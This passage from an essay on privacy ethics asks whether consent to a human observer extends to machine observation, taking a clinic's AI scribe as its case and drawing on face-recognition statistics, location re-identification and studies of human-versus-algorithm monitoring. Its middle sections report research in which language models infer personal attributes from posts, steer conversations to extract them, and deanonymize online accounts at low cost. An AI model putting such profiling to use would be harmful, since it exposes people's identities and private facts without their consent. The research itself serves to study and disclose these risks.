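The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Müller supports premise 1 with a survey of American programs after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One of them, Total Information Awareness, would have combined bank, tax, medical and travel records. According to a 2002 presentation, its aim was to "read everything without reading everything". Müller takes premise 2 for granted but allows that there may be a gray area.

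Premise 3 needs more support. Müller argues that nobody's privacy is violated unless someone understands the information, which makes understanding necessary for a violation, but premise 3 requires it to be sufficient. His view that people may authorize uses of their data can fill part of the gap. A phone company that has permission to store call records for billing doesn't have permission to analyze them for anything else. But a card company that has permission to prevent fraud may search for suspicious patterns that nobody had thought of when the customer signed up. So premise 3 should say that a machine breaches privacy if it understands data that it has no authority to analyze. Müller would also have to explain why a machine that understands counts as "someone", since he describes privacy in terms of access by other persons.

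He supports premise 4 by arguing that pattern analysis yields only probabilities. Because terrorists are so rare, a program set to miss very few of them will flag a great many innocent people. He cites 2006 press reports of a US terrorism list with 325,000 names, which officials said represented more than 200,000 people, and argues that nearly all of them must have been innocent. Someone has to review each case before the output is useful, and that person sees the data. He adds that a computer's flag isn't strong enough evidence to justify the review.

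This argument is persuasive for terrorist hunting in the 2000s, but many analyses don't need a human to finish them. Müller thinks it would be silly to worry about a phone company's computer that adds up minutes and prints a bill. He also relies on experts who warned that data mining should not trigger police action automatically, which implies that it could.

The scribe raises a further problem for premise 4. A human completes its work, because the doctor checks the draft. But Ana was already talking to the doctor, so the doctor learns nothing she didn't mean to disclose. Human involvement counts against the clinic only when it includes someone Ana hadn't permitted or shows a permitted person more than she had allowed. Müller's premise needs that qualification too.

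### If the machine can finish the job

Müller wrote that almost everyone agreed that computers don't understand anything, citing the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that no computer could understand merely by being a computer. That agreement is harder to take for granted now that language models can read a transcript, summarize it and judge whether the doctor listened, so the dilemma may seem out of date.

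Premise 2 allows for machines of both kinds, so the dilemma never depended on the agreement. If language models understand what they read, premise 3 applies to them. Macnish's defense of automated surveillance would also fail for them, because he exempts only systems that don't understand. Posner could keep his exemption by insisting on sentience, but he would have to explain why a reader that understands everything Ana said intrudes less if it feels nothing.

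The dilemma faces a bigger problem if language models *don't* understand. An insurer could run transcripts through a model that detects the drinking in Ana's family and raises her premium without any employee looking. If Searle is right, nothing has understood Ana, yet the analysis needed no human to complete it. Premise 4 is false of this system and premise 3 doesn't apply to it, so Müller's argument fails in the case where a patient would most want it to work.

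One could repair the account by requiring less of "understanding". If a scribe files the remark about the brother under family history, not under Ana's own habits, it has got right something that a careful listener would get right, whatever goes on inside it. Elliott and Soifer also require the observer to attach a meaning that includes the observer's own reaction, and they don't think a profile produced by AI comes close to one person's perception of another. They had in mind profiles like those behind credit ratings. A model that writes "the patient seemed evasive about alcohol" produces something nearer to what the trainee might think. Philosophers haven't settled whether such a model has reacted to Ana or only produced the words of a reaction, but in either case the sentence can affect her care once another doctor reads it.

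Kerr tries to show that an observer can reduce a person's privacy without sentience or human-level understanding. He starts from a formula that philosophers of knowledge have applied to privacy, which says that a person has privacy about a fact, in relation to some observer, if and only if the observer doesn't know that fact. He then argues that something short of knowledge can also reduce privacy, such as a true belief that comes from a reliable process. The observer needn't be able to defend its belief, just as a cat knows a bird when it sees one but can't say why its eyes are trustworthy. Kerr accepts that an observer also needs some grasp of the relevant concepts, because a thermometer is reliable and nobody thinks it knows the temperature.

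Kerr's example of a machine that qualifies is Xavier, a robot built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Xavier estimated its position from uncertain sensor readings and revised the estimate as it moved. Kerr says that it formed beliefs about its position and acted on them. But "belief" is a technical term in robotics for a set of probabilities, and I think a robot that can estimate its place in a corridor well is very different from one that knows about a patient's brother. Kerr also makes a point that doesn't depend on Xavier, which is that machines can act on what they infer about people, without any human being aware of it, and so affect those people's lives and opportunities.

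Kerr thinks that devices such as Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, as they were in 2019, didn't reduce anyone's privacy unless they passed information on, because they couldn't form beliefs. Surprisingly, the same reasoning implies that a simple tape recorder on the doctor's desk doesn't reduce Ana's privacy. It is harder to say this of the scribe, which sorts and interprets what she said. If she minds the lasting copy more than the sorting, Kerr's theory doesn't account for her complaint. He would probably accept this, since he says he is explaining when privacy is reduced, not when somebody has been wronged.

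### Dogs and speed signs

Other writers ask what observation does to the person observed. In *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier recalls a Google executive who defended scanning Gmail messages for advertising by comparing it to being seen naked by a dog. Schneier thinks people are relaxed around dogs because a dog doesn't understand what it sees, remember it or base later decisions on it as a person would, and because it can't tell anyone. A computer may lack understanding too, but it can store what it takes in, act on it and pass it to people.

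Elliott and Soifer's cat and Schneier's dog are similar examples, but they reach opposite conclusions because they focus on different things a pet lacks. Elliott and Soifer consider only understanding, so they think the computer resembles the pet. Schneier also considers memory, action and communication, and in those respects the computer differs from the pet. The dispute is partly verbal, since Elliott and Soifer agree that computers can seriously harm people but don't call that harm a loss of privacy. Someone deciding whether to let a program listen has reason to care about the harm, whatever it is called.

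Jay Stanley, in an article carried by the American Civil Liberties Union of Texas, argues that people fear being watched because of the consequences, not because the watcher is sentient. His example is the roadside sign that shows drivers their speed. It doesn't identify anyone, keep a record or report to the police, yet drivers slow down. Stanley expects the effect to fade as drivers learn that the sign has no consequences, much as students learn to ignore a teacher who shouts but never punishes, though he admits he doesn't know whether it does. The sign may also work by reminding drivers that a police officer could see them, or because some of them suspect that it does report them.

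Stanley's view explains why Ana might object to the insurer's model but not to live captions that vanish from a screen. It is less convincing about human observers, because most of us would object to the perfect voyeur even though his watching has no consequences for anyone. Elliott and Soifer explain that objection well, but they have to say that the insurer's model did not invade Ana's privacy. Neither account covers everything she might reasonably want a say in.

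Calo is concerned with the feeling of having company. In one experiment he cites, 96 volunteers played a game in which they could anonymously give money or keep it, and they gave about 30 percent more when they saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. In another study, people paid for coffee on the honor system far more often under a picture of eyes than under a picture of flowers. Calo worries that machines with faces and voices will spread into bedrooms and bathrooms and leave people with little solitude, even if they collect no information. Stanley replies that people will get used to machines that can't affect them, and he finds the evidence against this thin. The experiments also measure generosity and honesty, which are only indirect signs that someone feels watched.

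Even if Calo is right, the feeling of being watched is a poor guide to whether a clinic needs permission. A friendly robot that stores nothing might make Ana more self-conscious than a phone that keeps every word. A hidden phone wouldn't make her self-conscious at all, but the clinic would still need her consent to use it. Calo has identified an additional drawback of some machines.

### "Only machines see it"

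The discussion so far rests on the assumption that no person looks at the data. Patients and customers usually have to take this on trust, and organizations have sometimes used words in ways that make it hard to check. Schneier reports that the US Defense Department didn't count data as "collected" until a person had looked at or analyzed them. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, compared the NSA's stored data to a library in which most of the books stay on the shelf. Schneier answers that a friend with thousands of books at home has collected them all, including the ones he hasn't read.

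Prosecutors relied on the difference between machines and people long before Snowden. *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, an essay by Samir Chopra in The Nation, recounts that in 1995 federal prosecutors obtained a wiretap order to inspect all the e-mail on Harvard's network after hackers had routed attacks through it. The US attorney claimed that the search of millions of messages had not violated the users' privacy. But the purpose of such a search is to find the messages investigators want. Calo quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who predicted in 1976 that machines able to recognize speech would discard the "uninteresting" conversations and give human agents transcripts of the rest. "Only machines see it" is false for people whose conversations the machine picks out, and people can't know in advance whether theirs will be.

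Companies also have people listen to recordings to improve the machine. Speech recognition learns from examples labeled by human annotators, as Brown (2023) explains in *Beyond Privacy Concerns*, and consumers and privacy advocates were alarmed that people reviewed recordings from Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. In April 2019 journalists revealed that a worldwide team, including contractors, was listening to recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers, and Amazon acknowledged the practice. Amazon had told customers that it used their requests to train its speech-recognition systems, but it had not plainly told them that people would do some of the listening.

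To most customers, "we use your requests to train our systems" sounds like a description of something a computer does, though an expert might have guessed that people would listen, since people label the data used to train such systems. On Dougherty's view, consent covers what the available evidence supports. Amazon's sentence is good evidence that customers agreed to software learning from their voices, but poor evidence that they agreed to a stranger hearing them argue in the kitchen. Amazon could have removed the ambiguity with a few more words, so it is hard to see why customers should be held to the broader reading.

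People may also say things to a machine precisely because it isn't a person. Calo describes SGT Star, a virtual recruiter on the US Army's website. At the time, gay soldiers could serve only if they kept their sexuality to themselves, and a potential recruit might have asked SGT Star a question about the policy that he would never have asked a human recruiter. The Army recorded every chat. SGT Star's script disclosed that the Army kept and reviewed the conversations, but only if a user asked about privacy. Such a recruit would have spoken because no human was listening, and letting a human read the chat later takes away that condition after he has relied on it.

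In 2026 reporters described workers who had reviewed footage from people's smart glasses. Human review is a bigger problem when the camera is worn on the face, even without face recognition, because the reviewer sees whoever the wearer was looking at. Those people don't see the notice in the wearer's settings, and the wearer may not learn much from it either. Someone who allows a company to use footage "to improve the product" could reasonably imagine software comparing images, without realizing that an employee might watch a family at breakfast.

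Permission given to a machine usually doesn't extend to the people behind it, for the same reason that permission given to the trainee doesn't extend to her roommate. An employee of the supplier can also form an opinion of Ana, which Elliott and Soifer say the program can't do. And a company that defends its program by saying that no person sees the data concedes that it would matter if a person did. Posner concedes this too, since he thinks that searches by people are the ones that should raise legal questions.

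If the clinic tells Ana that the supplier's staff may listen to a sample of recordings to check the program's accuracy, and she agrees, her permission covers that listening. Some human contact may need no special mention. Patients know that clinics have receptionists who handle letters and technicians who repair computers, so a technician who glimpses a line of a transcript while fixing a fault probably stays within what Ana accepted. It would be different if the technician played the whole appointment out of curiosity. NHS England's rule against using scribe data to train new AI products removes one of the main reasons for a supplier's staff to listen.

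Chopra (2014), in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, proposes that the law treat smart programs as the legal agents of whoever deploys them, which he thinks would protect privacy better. A friend of his objected that the law already has a model for milder intrusions in the dog sniff, which people consider less harmful than a search by hand. A scan may do less harm, but a police dog has a handler who acts when it barks, and we hold the handler responsible for the search. If Ana's scribe were the supplier's agent, the supplier would find it harder to disown what the program had taken in by arguing that no employee had read it, though its employees would still need her permission to listen.

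## What can a machine learn from a view that a person could not?

Ana's permission for the trainee doesn't extend to a machine if the two differ in a way that matters, and one obvious possible difference is what each can learn from the same scene. Suppose Ana's brother drives her to the clinic and sits in the waiting room, under a security camera. The receptionist glances at him and sees a man she doesn't know. The camera captures much the same view, but software connected to it might identify him by his face, find him in last year's footage, match his visit with other records or infer something about his health. People can do all of this to some extent, but machines are far better at some of these tasks and only cheaper at others.

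### Putting a name to a face

The receptionist can name the brother only if she has met him or seen his picture. In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) asked 25 participants to spend an hour listing people they knew personally and another hour listing famous people. The participants listed 362 acquaintances on average and were still adding more when the time ran out. They also looked at photographs of 3,441 public figures and recognized between four and five for every one they had recalled. The researchers estimated from these results that a person knows about 5,000 faces, with everyone they tested falling between 1,000 and 10,000. Some people know far fewer. In a survey of 29 people with face blindness, reported in *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, 20 said they could recognize fewer than ten familiar faces.

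Software can name a person the first time it records them, as long as someone has supplied a labeled photograph of that person. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from around the world, describes the steps in *Face Recognition* (2026). The program turns a photograph into a face template, a list of numbers that it can compare with other templates. Two photographs of the same person don't produce identical templates, because the lighting, the angle and the person's age change. The program therefore computes a similarity score, and if the score reaches a threshold, it treats the two photographs as showing one person. The system's owner chooses the threshold. Lowering it produces more false matches between different people, and raising it causes the program to miss more true matches.

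To name a stranger, the program compares his template with every template in a gallery of known people, and each comparison is another chance to make a mistake. Let the false match rate be the probability that one comparison wrongly matches two different people, and let N be the number of people in the gallery. If the stranger isn't in the gallery, the probability that the search returns at least one wrong person is:

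1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

The part in parentheses is the chance that a single comparison avoids a false match. The search returns no candidates only if all N comparisons avoid one. The expected number of wrong candidates is N times the false match rate.

| People in gallery | False match rate | Expected wrong candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in a million | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
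| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1% |

So if the clinic searched for the brother in a gallery of ten million other people, at one false match per million comparisons, it would get about ten wrong names. It could raise the threshold until the false match rate fell to one in a billion, but then it would miss more of the people who are in the gallery. Grother notes that some algorithms don't follow the formula and return false positives at a roughly constant rate as the gallery grows.

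A small list also produces false matches if the system checks enough people against it. In Grother's example, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, at one false match per million comparisons. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so the casino wrongly flags about five people a day. If one real cheat turns up that day, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

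The false match rate also varies between groups. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm, using the same threshold for everyone, falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another in about one in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72. At the rate for the Nigerian women, searching for one of them in a gallery of 500 others from the same group would return about seven wrong candidates. A clinic that tested its camera only on young Polish men would badly misjudge how often it misidentifies other patients.

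With good photographs, the best algorithms now miss very few people. In early 2023 the French company IDEMIA correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a NIST search of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for NEC, a Japanese competitor. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in the 12-million mugshot search and had cut its errors in searches for visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement does not give the error rate itself.

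Ordinary face recognition products are accurate too. NIST has tested over 350 algorithms on the simpler task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked slightly above the middle missed about 1.1 percent of true matches between border photographs when set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

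Grother also tested the software on himself by adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching the gallery with ten algorithms. They ranked him first even when he used a photograph in shadow or one from 2014 in full profile, though other pictures of him gave weak matches or none.

A person doing the same search by hand, at five seconds per photograph, would need almost seven years of full-time work to get through ten million. The results would also be poor, because people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. Grother rates software far above humans at this, especially humans who are tired, rushed or untrained. He also cites a 2018 study in which accuracy varied widely among forensic examiners and other skilled people, though some got a perfect score.

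Humans may still do better at recognizing people they know well, telling twins and siblings apart, and ruling out a match because one photograph shows a small feature that the other lacks. If Ana's brother had an identical twin, she could probably tell which of them was in a photograph that the software would match to either.

People often make the final decision in police face searches. Investigators may set no threshold and ask the system for a fixed number of candidates. If the person they want isn't in the gallery, the system still returns a full list, and a human reviewer has to reject every name on it. Grother presents the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, two men whom police wrongly arrested after face searches. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the system's errors if the reviewer has to compare faces in a way that people do badly.

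### Keeping what it saw

Jenkins and colleagues' experiment also shows that human memory for faces is unreliable. They showed participants two different photographs of each public figure, in separate sessions. Participants recognized 1,145 people on average in one set and 1,211 in the other, but only 775 in both, so they often recognized a person in one photograph and not in the other. They also recalled far fewer people without a picture to prompt them than they recognized with one.

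If someone asks the receptionist a year later whether Ana's brother came in alone, she can't check what she didn't notice at the time, but anyone with access to stored footage can. They can use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when Ana and her brother walked in, even if they weren't there themselves. Grother points out that a photograph in a gallery can be labeled with any information, and uses himself as the example, with one picture labeled with a flight he took and another with a talk he gave. A search for his face brings up the label along with the picture.

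A camera doesn't need AI to keep an exact copy that other people can play, since tape recorders did that in the 1970s. AI makes recordings much easier to search. A year of waiting-room video used to be safe in practice because nobody would watch it all, but software can now find every appearance of one face.

Stored faces do become harder to match as people age. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm, searching for people ten years after they were photographed as young teenagers, missed 15.5 percent of the girls and 22.3 percent of the boys. Most parents would easily recognize their own child after ten years. The algorithm did best with people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60.

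The receptionist could also keep a notebook of who came in and when. It would have some of the footage's advantages, and patients might object to it for the same reason. But she would have to decide what to write, so her notebook would mostly contain what she found interesting at the time.

### Linking scattered records

A phone company's location records can identify someone even after the company removes the names. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Thousands of phones may be near Ana's clinic at ten on a Monday morning, but only a few of those are also near her office that afternoon, and fewer still are near her sister's house on Saturday. By the fourth point there is usually one phone left. A colleague who happens to know four of Ana's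 movements could find her record and read the rest, including her visits to the clinic.

Some researchers objected that the result depended on a small dataset, and that in a whole country many people would share the same four points. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that only about 1 percent of people would be unique in a dataset of roughly 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested the objection with three months of phone records from a million people. The records gave each person's position to within about a square kilometer and an hour. Two points singled out 69 percent of people, three points 93 percent and four points 98 percent.

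They then built a statistical model of how people move and used it to estimate that four points would single out 93 percent of a population of 60 million. To find a minimum that doesn't depend on the model, they proved that the share of people singled out falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, provided that people's movements are roughly independent. If the share kept falling as fast as it was falling at one million people, it would reach 22 percent at 60 million, so the true share can't be lower than that. With five points, the minimum rises to 87 percent.

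The gap between 22 and 93 percent is wide, but even 22 percent is well above the 5 percent risk that a United Nations data center treats as acceptable, which is a problem for anyone who relies on removing names. Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested El Emam's method on their own data. Starting from 200,000 people and two known points, it predicted that 30 percent would be unique among a million, but the actual figure was about 70 percent.

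People have linked real datasets in this way. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how researchers identified users in a set of Netflix ratings by comparing the ratings with reviews on the film website IMDb. It also describes how New York taxi records could reveal celebrities' journeys, because paparazzi photographs often showed the cab's number. Someone with a photograph of an actor getting into a taxi could find the trip in the records and learn where the actor got out.

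Other people's records can also help predict someone's movements. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* estimates that the movements of a person's acquaintances can contain up to 94 percent of the information useful for predicting where that person goes. For strangers who tend to be in the same places at similar times, the figure is up to 85 percent. These are upper limits on the information available, so they don't mean that anyone can predict a person's movements 94 percent of the time. Still, if Ana's brother left his phone at home, his movements could remain fairly predictable from her phone's records.

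If the trainee saw Ana at the clinic on Monday and at the supermarket on Thursday, she would have two points but no records to look them up in. With the phone company's file and a simple search tool, she could link them as the software does. Linking takes very little intelligence, but it requires the file, which the trainee doesn't have.

### Working out what nobody said

Inference seems to need more intelligence, and for a long time people who wrote under made-up names online could assume that nobody would bother to infer personal facts from their posts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test of whether language models can do this with ordinary posts. In one example, somebody complains about being stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn." GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers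 make that maneuver.

The researchers took 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, containing 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could tell about eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases. They then gave nine language models only the comments and counted how often the models' answers agreed with theirs, leaving out labels they weren't fairly sure of.

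GPT-4's first answer agreed with the human labelers' 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three answers did so 95.2 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8 percent, and least accurate on income, at 62.5 percent, though the researchers had only 40 income labels. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as the human labelers and worked 240 times faster, which would cut the labelers' 112 hours to about half an hour. After a commercial tool removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

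These scores measure agreement with human readers, since the researchers' own judgments served as the correct answers. If the researchers misread a profile and GPT-4 read it correctly, GPT-4's answer counted as an error. The test therefore can't show in general that the model learned more than a person could have. A partial exception is the 51 facts that the researchers had been able to infer only from the name of a forum, such as one about Houston. GPT-4 inferred many of these without seeing the names. The researchers had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, so the scores would probably be lower for randomly chosen posts.

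A chatbot can also steer a conversation toward what its operator wants to know. Staab and colleagues tested this with simulated users who were told not to reveal their age, sex or location. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 percent of the time. A nosy trainee could also do this to Ana, but not to thousands of patients at once.

Photographs contain similar clues. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell where a picture was taken. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a kilometer for 60 percent of the images in one dataset, but for only 19 and 12.5 percent in two others. Much probably depends on what the pictures show. In another test, described in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 located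 50 private selfies far more accurately than non-experts did. This result doesn't show how o3 would compare with experts. Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests, so current models may well do better.

Suppose Ana once wrote about her brother's drinking on a forum, under a made-up name. A language model might be able to connect the account to her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 338 users of the technology site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and access to the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

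Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying very hard to hide, so these people were probably easier to find than Ana would be. The researchers acknowledge this. They also tested the agent on redacted interviews with 33 scientists, whose identities they had to check by hand. It seems to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest.

A separate test used a system that searched a fixed set of profiles and was set to withhold uncertain answers, so that about 99 percent of the answers it gave would be right. It linked 45.1 percent of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method that didn't use language models. It did much worse with people who revealed little besides their taste in films, matching only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across different film forums.

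Lermen and colleagues don't think their agent noticed anything that a skilled investigator would have missed, but it did in minutes what might take an investigator hours. Until recently, Ana was safe on the forum mainly because she wasn't worth that much of an investigator's time.

### Wrong answers and unreadable faces

Wrong inferences also cause harm. When an agent named 251 Hacker News users, 25 of the names were wrong, so 25 strangers could be blamed for what someone else wrote. A person following the same clues could make the same mistake once, but a company running the agent on a million accounts could wrongly name tens of thousands of people, most of whom would never find out.

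The evidence is weakest for software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but are often angry without scowling and often scowl for other reasons. Better cameras won't fix this. Developers of face recognition can check their results against records of who is in each photograph, but developers of emotion software often have only other people's opinions of how someone looked, so their program can be trained at best to predict those opinions. If it labels Ana "hostile" when she is squinting at a bright window, the trainee can judge better because she can see the window and ask Ana how she feels.

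### Differences of kind and of degree

Machine inference differs from human inference mostly in degree. A well-informed reader with Ana's posts and enough time could reach most of the conclusions a language model reaches. The best humans are also very good at judging whether two photographs show the same man. A difference of degree can still matter a great deal if it makes a search practical to run on everybody, even if a person could do the same thing in a single case.

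A machine can keep an exact copy of what it observes, which makes it different in kind from a person, at least from one who only watches and listens. It is also different in kind because it can name strangers. A person recognizes people they have come across before, so Ana's brother can look around the waiting room and get a fair idea of whether anyone there knows him, but he can't tell by looking at a camera whether his face is among those stored for it to match.

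As a defender of the parity view could point out, this difference comes from the gallery rather than the machine. The receptionist could also learn the brother's name by photographing him with her phone and running the picture through a face search website. But this gives the parity view little support because, as with the trainee's tape recorder, permission to look wouldn't cover her search any more than it covers the camera's. It also follows that a machine scribe with only Ana's conversation to work from, and no gallery or other records, learns little about her or her brother that an attentive trainee wouldn't.

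## Do people mind machine observation more or less than human observation?

Ana might mind the program less than the trainee, because software won't think badly of her family. She might also mind it more, because the trainee can tell that she is worried about her brother's drinking and not describing her own, and the program might not. Her feelings don't settle what she permitted, but how patients generally feel is relevant to what a clinic may assume when a patient says nothing. Researchers have described or staged much the same monitoring, sometimes by a person and sometimes by an algorithm, and their results conflict on which people mind more.

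### An algorithm instead of an analyst

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments with 3,499 participants. In the first, 117 undergraduates expected to take a standardized test while an app tracked their behavior, such as how long they spent on each question. They could choose to have either an algorithm or a company analyst analyze the data. Both versions of the app promised the same improvement in performance and sent feedback by text message. Seventy-nine percent chose the algorithm. Ninety-one students later described being tracked. Of those who thought only an algorithm was involved, 17 percent mentioned worries about being judged, compared with 36 percent of those who thought a person was overseeing it.

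In the second experiment, 215 business students compared two job offers with the same pay, benefits and location. Both employers made staff wear badges that tracked their social interactions, but an algorithm controlled the badges at one company and an analyst did at the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the analyst. They also expected to worry less about judgment and have more autonomy with the algorithm. In a statistical model, these two expectations accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the two ratings. That fits the idea that people accept tracking by algorithms because they feel less judged, but the students answered all the questions in one sitting, so the model can't show which attitude caused which.

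Participants disliked the algorithm less than the analyst, but they didn't welcome it. Both ratings were below the middle of the scale. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a third company that didn't monitor anyone, people preferred that company to either of the others. In another experiment, 82 percent of people who imagined a job without monitoring liked their situation, compared with 47 percent of those who imagined being tracked by an algorithm and 40 or 41 percent of those who imagined being tracked by a person.

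*When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products* (2024), by the same two researchers, covers products that people buy for themselves. Across four studies with 2,601 US adults, people generally preferred sleep and fitness trackers that used only an algorithm to otherwise identical ones that involved a human analyst. The preference was weaker among people who were more satisfied with their fitness, perhaps because they had less reason to fear judgment.

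The last of these studies found an exception. People imagined wearing a device that tracked their dancing, with either an algorithm or an expert coach analyzing the data. Those who imagined dancing to lose weight preferred the algorithm, while those who imagined training for a televised competition preferred the coach, and by a wider margin. For a dancer about to perform for judges and an audience, the benefit of a coach's opinion outweighs the fear of it.

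### An algorithm that keeps score

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found nearly the opposite in four experiments. They first asked 107 people to recall one time a person had monitored and evaluated them and one time AI had. People remembered having less autonomy under the AI and wanting to resist it more. But the two occasions could have been very different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observer.

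The next two experiments staged the monitoring. In the first, 157 students met on Zoom in groups to invent themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was. The "AI" was only a Zoom account labeled "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them came up with an average of 6.1 ideas, and the others 8.4. When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31 percent of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of the other group.

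The research assistant had left the virtual room and come back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account had stayed throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a third experiment with 117 people. The AI group still produced fewer ideas than the other group, an average of 6.2 compared with 7.7, and reported much less autonomy.

The table gives the main results as effect sizes (d). An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Here, d is positive when the result favors the algorithm and negative when it favors the person.

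| Source | Situation | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2021 | Tracking during a test | Acceptance | 0.64 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2021 | Badges at work | Likelihood of taking the job | 0.54 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2021 | Badges at work | Autonomy | 0.45 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2024 | Sleep tracker | Desirability | 0.42 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2024 | Fitness watch, two studies | Desirability | 0.44 and 0.33 |
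| Raveendhran and Fast, 2024 | Dancing to lose weight | Desirability | 0.31 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, 2024 | Dancing in a competition | Desirability | −0.57 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Remembered monitoring | Autonomy | −0.32 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Inventing ideas, third experiment | Autonomy | −0.70 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Sales calls, to evaluate staff | Autonomy | −0.30 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Sales calls, to help staff improve | Autonomy | 0.13 (could be chance) |

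Most of these effects are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.44 means that a randomly chosen person rating the automated monitoring would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating the other kind about 62 percent of the time. The sizes aren't all strictly comparable, because in the test, badge and memory experiments the same people rated both observers, and the researchers divided the average difference between the two ratings by how much that difference varied from person to person.

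### Why the experiments disagree

Schlund and Zitek suggest that whether people mind monitoring more when an algorithm does it depends on what the monitoring is for. In their fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales while either an algorithm or a person analyzed a sample of their calls. Participants expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under the person when the company used the analysis to evaluate them, but not when it used the analysis to help them improve.

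Purpose can't be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast had already varied it. They told some of their 1,101 participants that a smart badge's data would serve only their personal development, and others that the company would use it for business and personnel decisions. People liked the second use less, but they still preferred the algorithm to the person, by 2.91 to 2.59. The size of this preference didn't differ significantly between the two purposes.

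The two teams also made different comparisons. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, a device collected the data in both conditions, and the human condition added a person who analyzed them. In Schlund and Zitek's Zoom experiments, the AI replaced the person. Ana could prefer the trainee to the scribe and also prefer a scribe that nobody reviews to one whose recordings a supplier's employee hears. Those preferences are consistent, but each team would have detected only one of them. This difference can't explain all the results, though, because the sales experiment used the same recorded calls in both conditions.

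Another possibility is that people have two fears about judgment. Raveendhran and Fast's participants feared that someone would think badly of them, which an algorithm seems unable to do. Schlund and Zitek argue that people also fear misjudgment by a system that can't take their circumstances into account. One participant complained that the AI went off while people were just trying to think. The complaint was fair, since the message didn't depend on what anyone had done. The Zoom experiments may therefore show how people react to unfair criticism from a machine more than how they react to its presence. A version in which the AI praised people would help separate these reactions.

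Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that loss of context matters. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers three times. Workers who felt more monitored by algorithms reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy. When workers also thought the system ignored context, the links with trust and fairness were stronger, but the link with privacy concern was weaker. This may be because a system that understands little about a worker seems less intrusive but also less able to treat them fairly. The researchers didn't assign workers to different levels of monitoring, so other differences between the workers' jobs could explain the pattern.

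Ana could fear both the student's judgment and the scribe's mistakes. She may hesitate to mention her brother in front of a student who might think less of her, and say more if only software is listening. Raveendhran and Fast cite a 2014 study of clinical interviews in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive information when they believed the virtual interviewer was automated. But if Ana knew a scribe could record her brother's drinking as her own, she might speak more carefully around the scribe than around the student.

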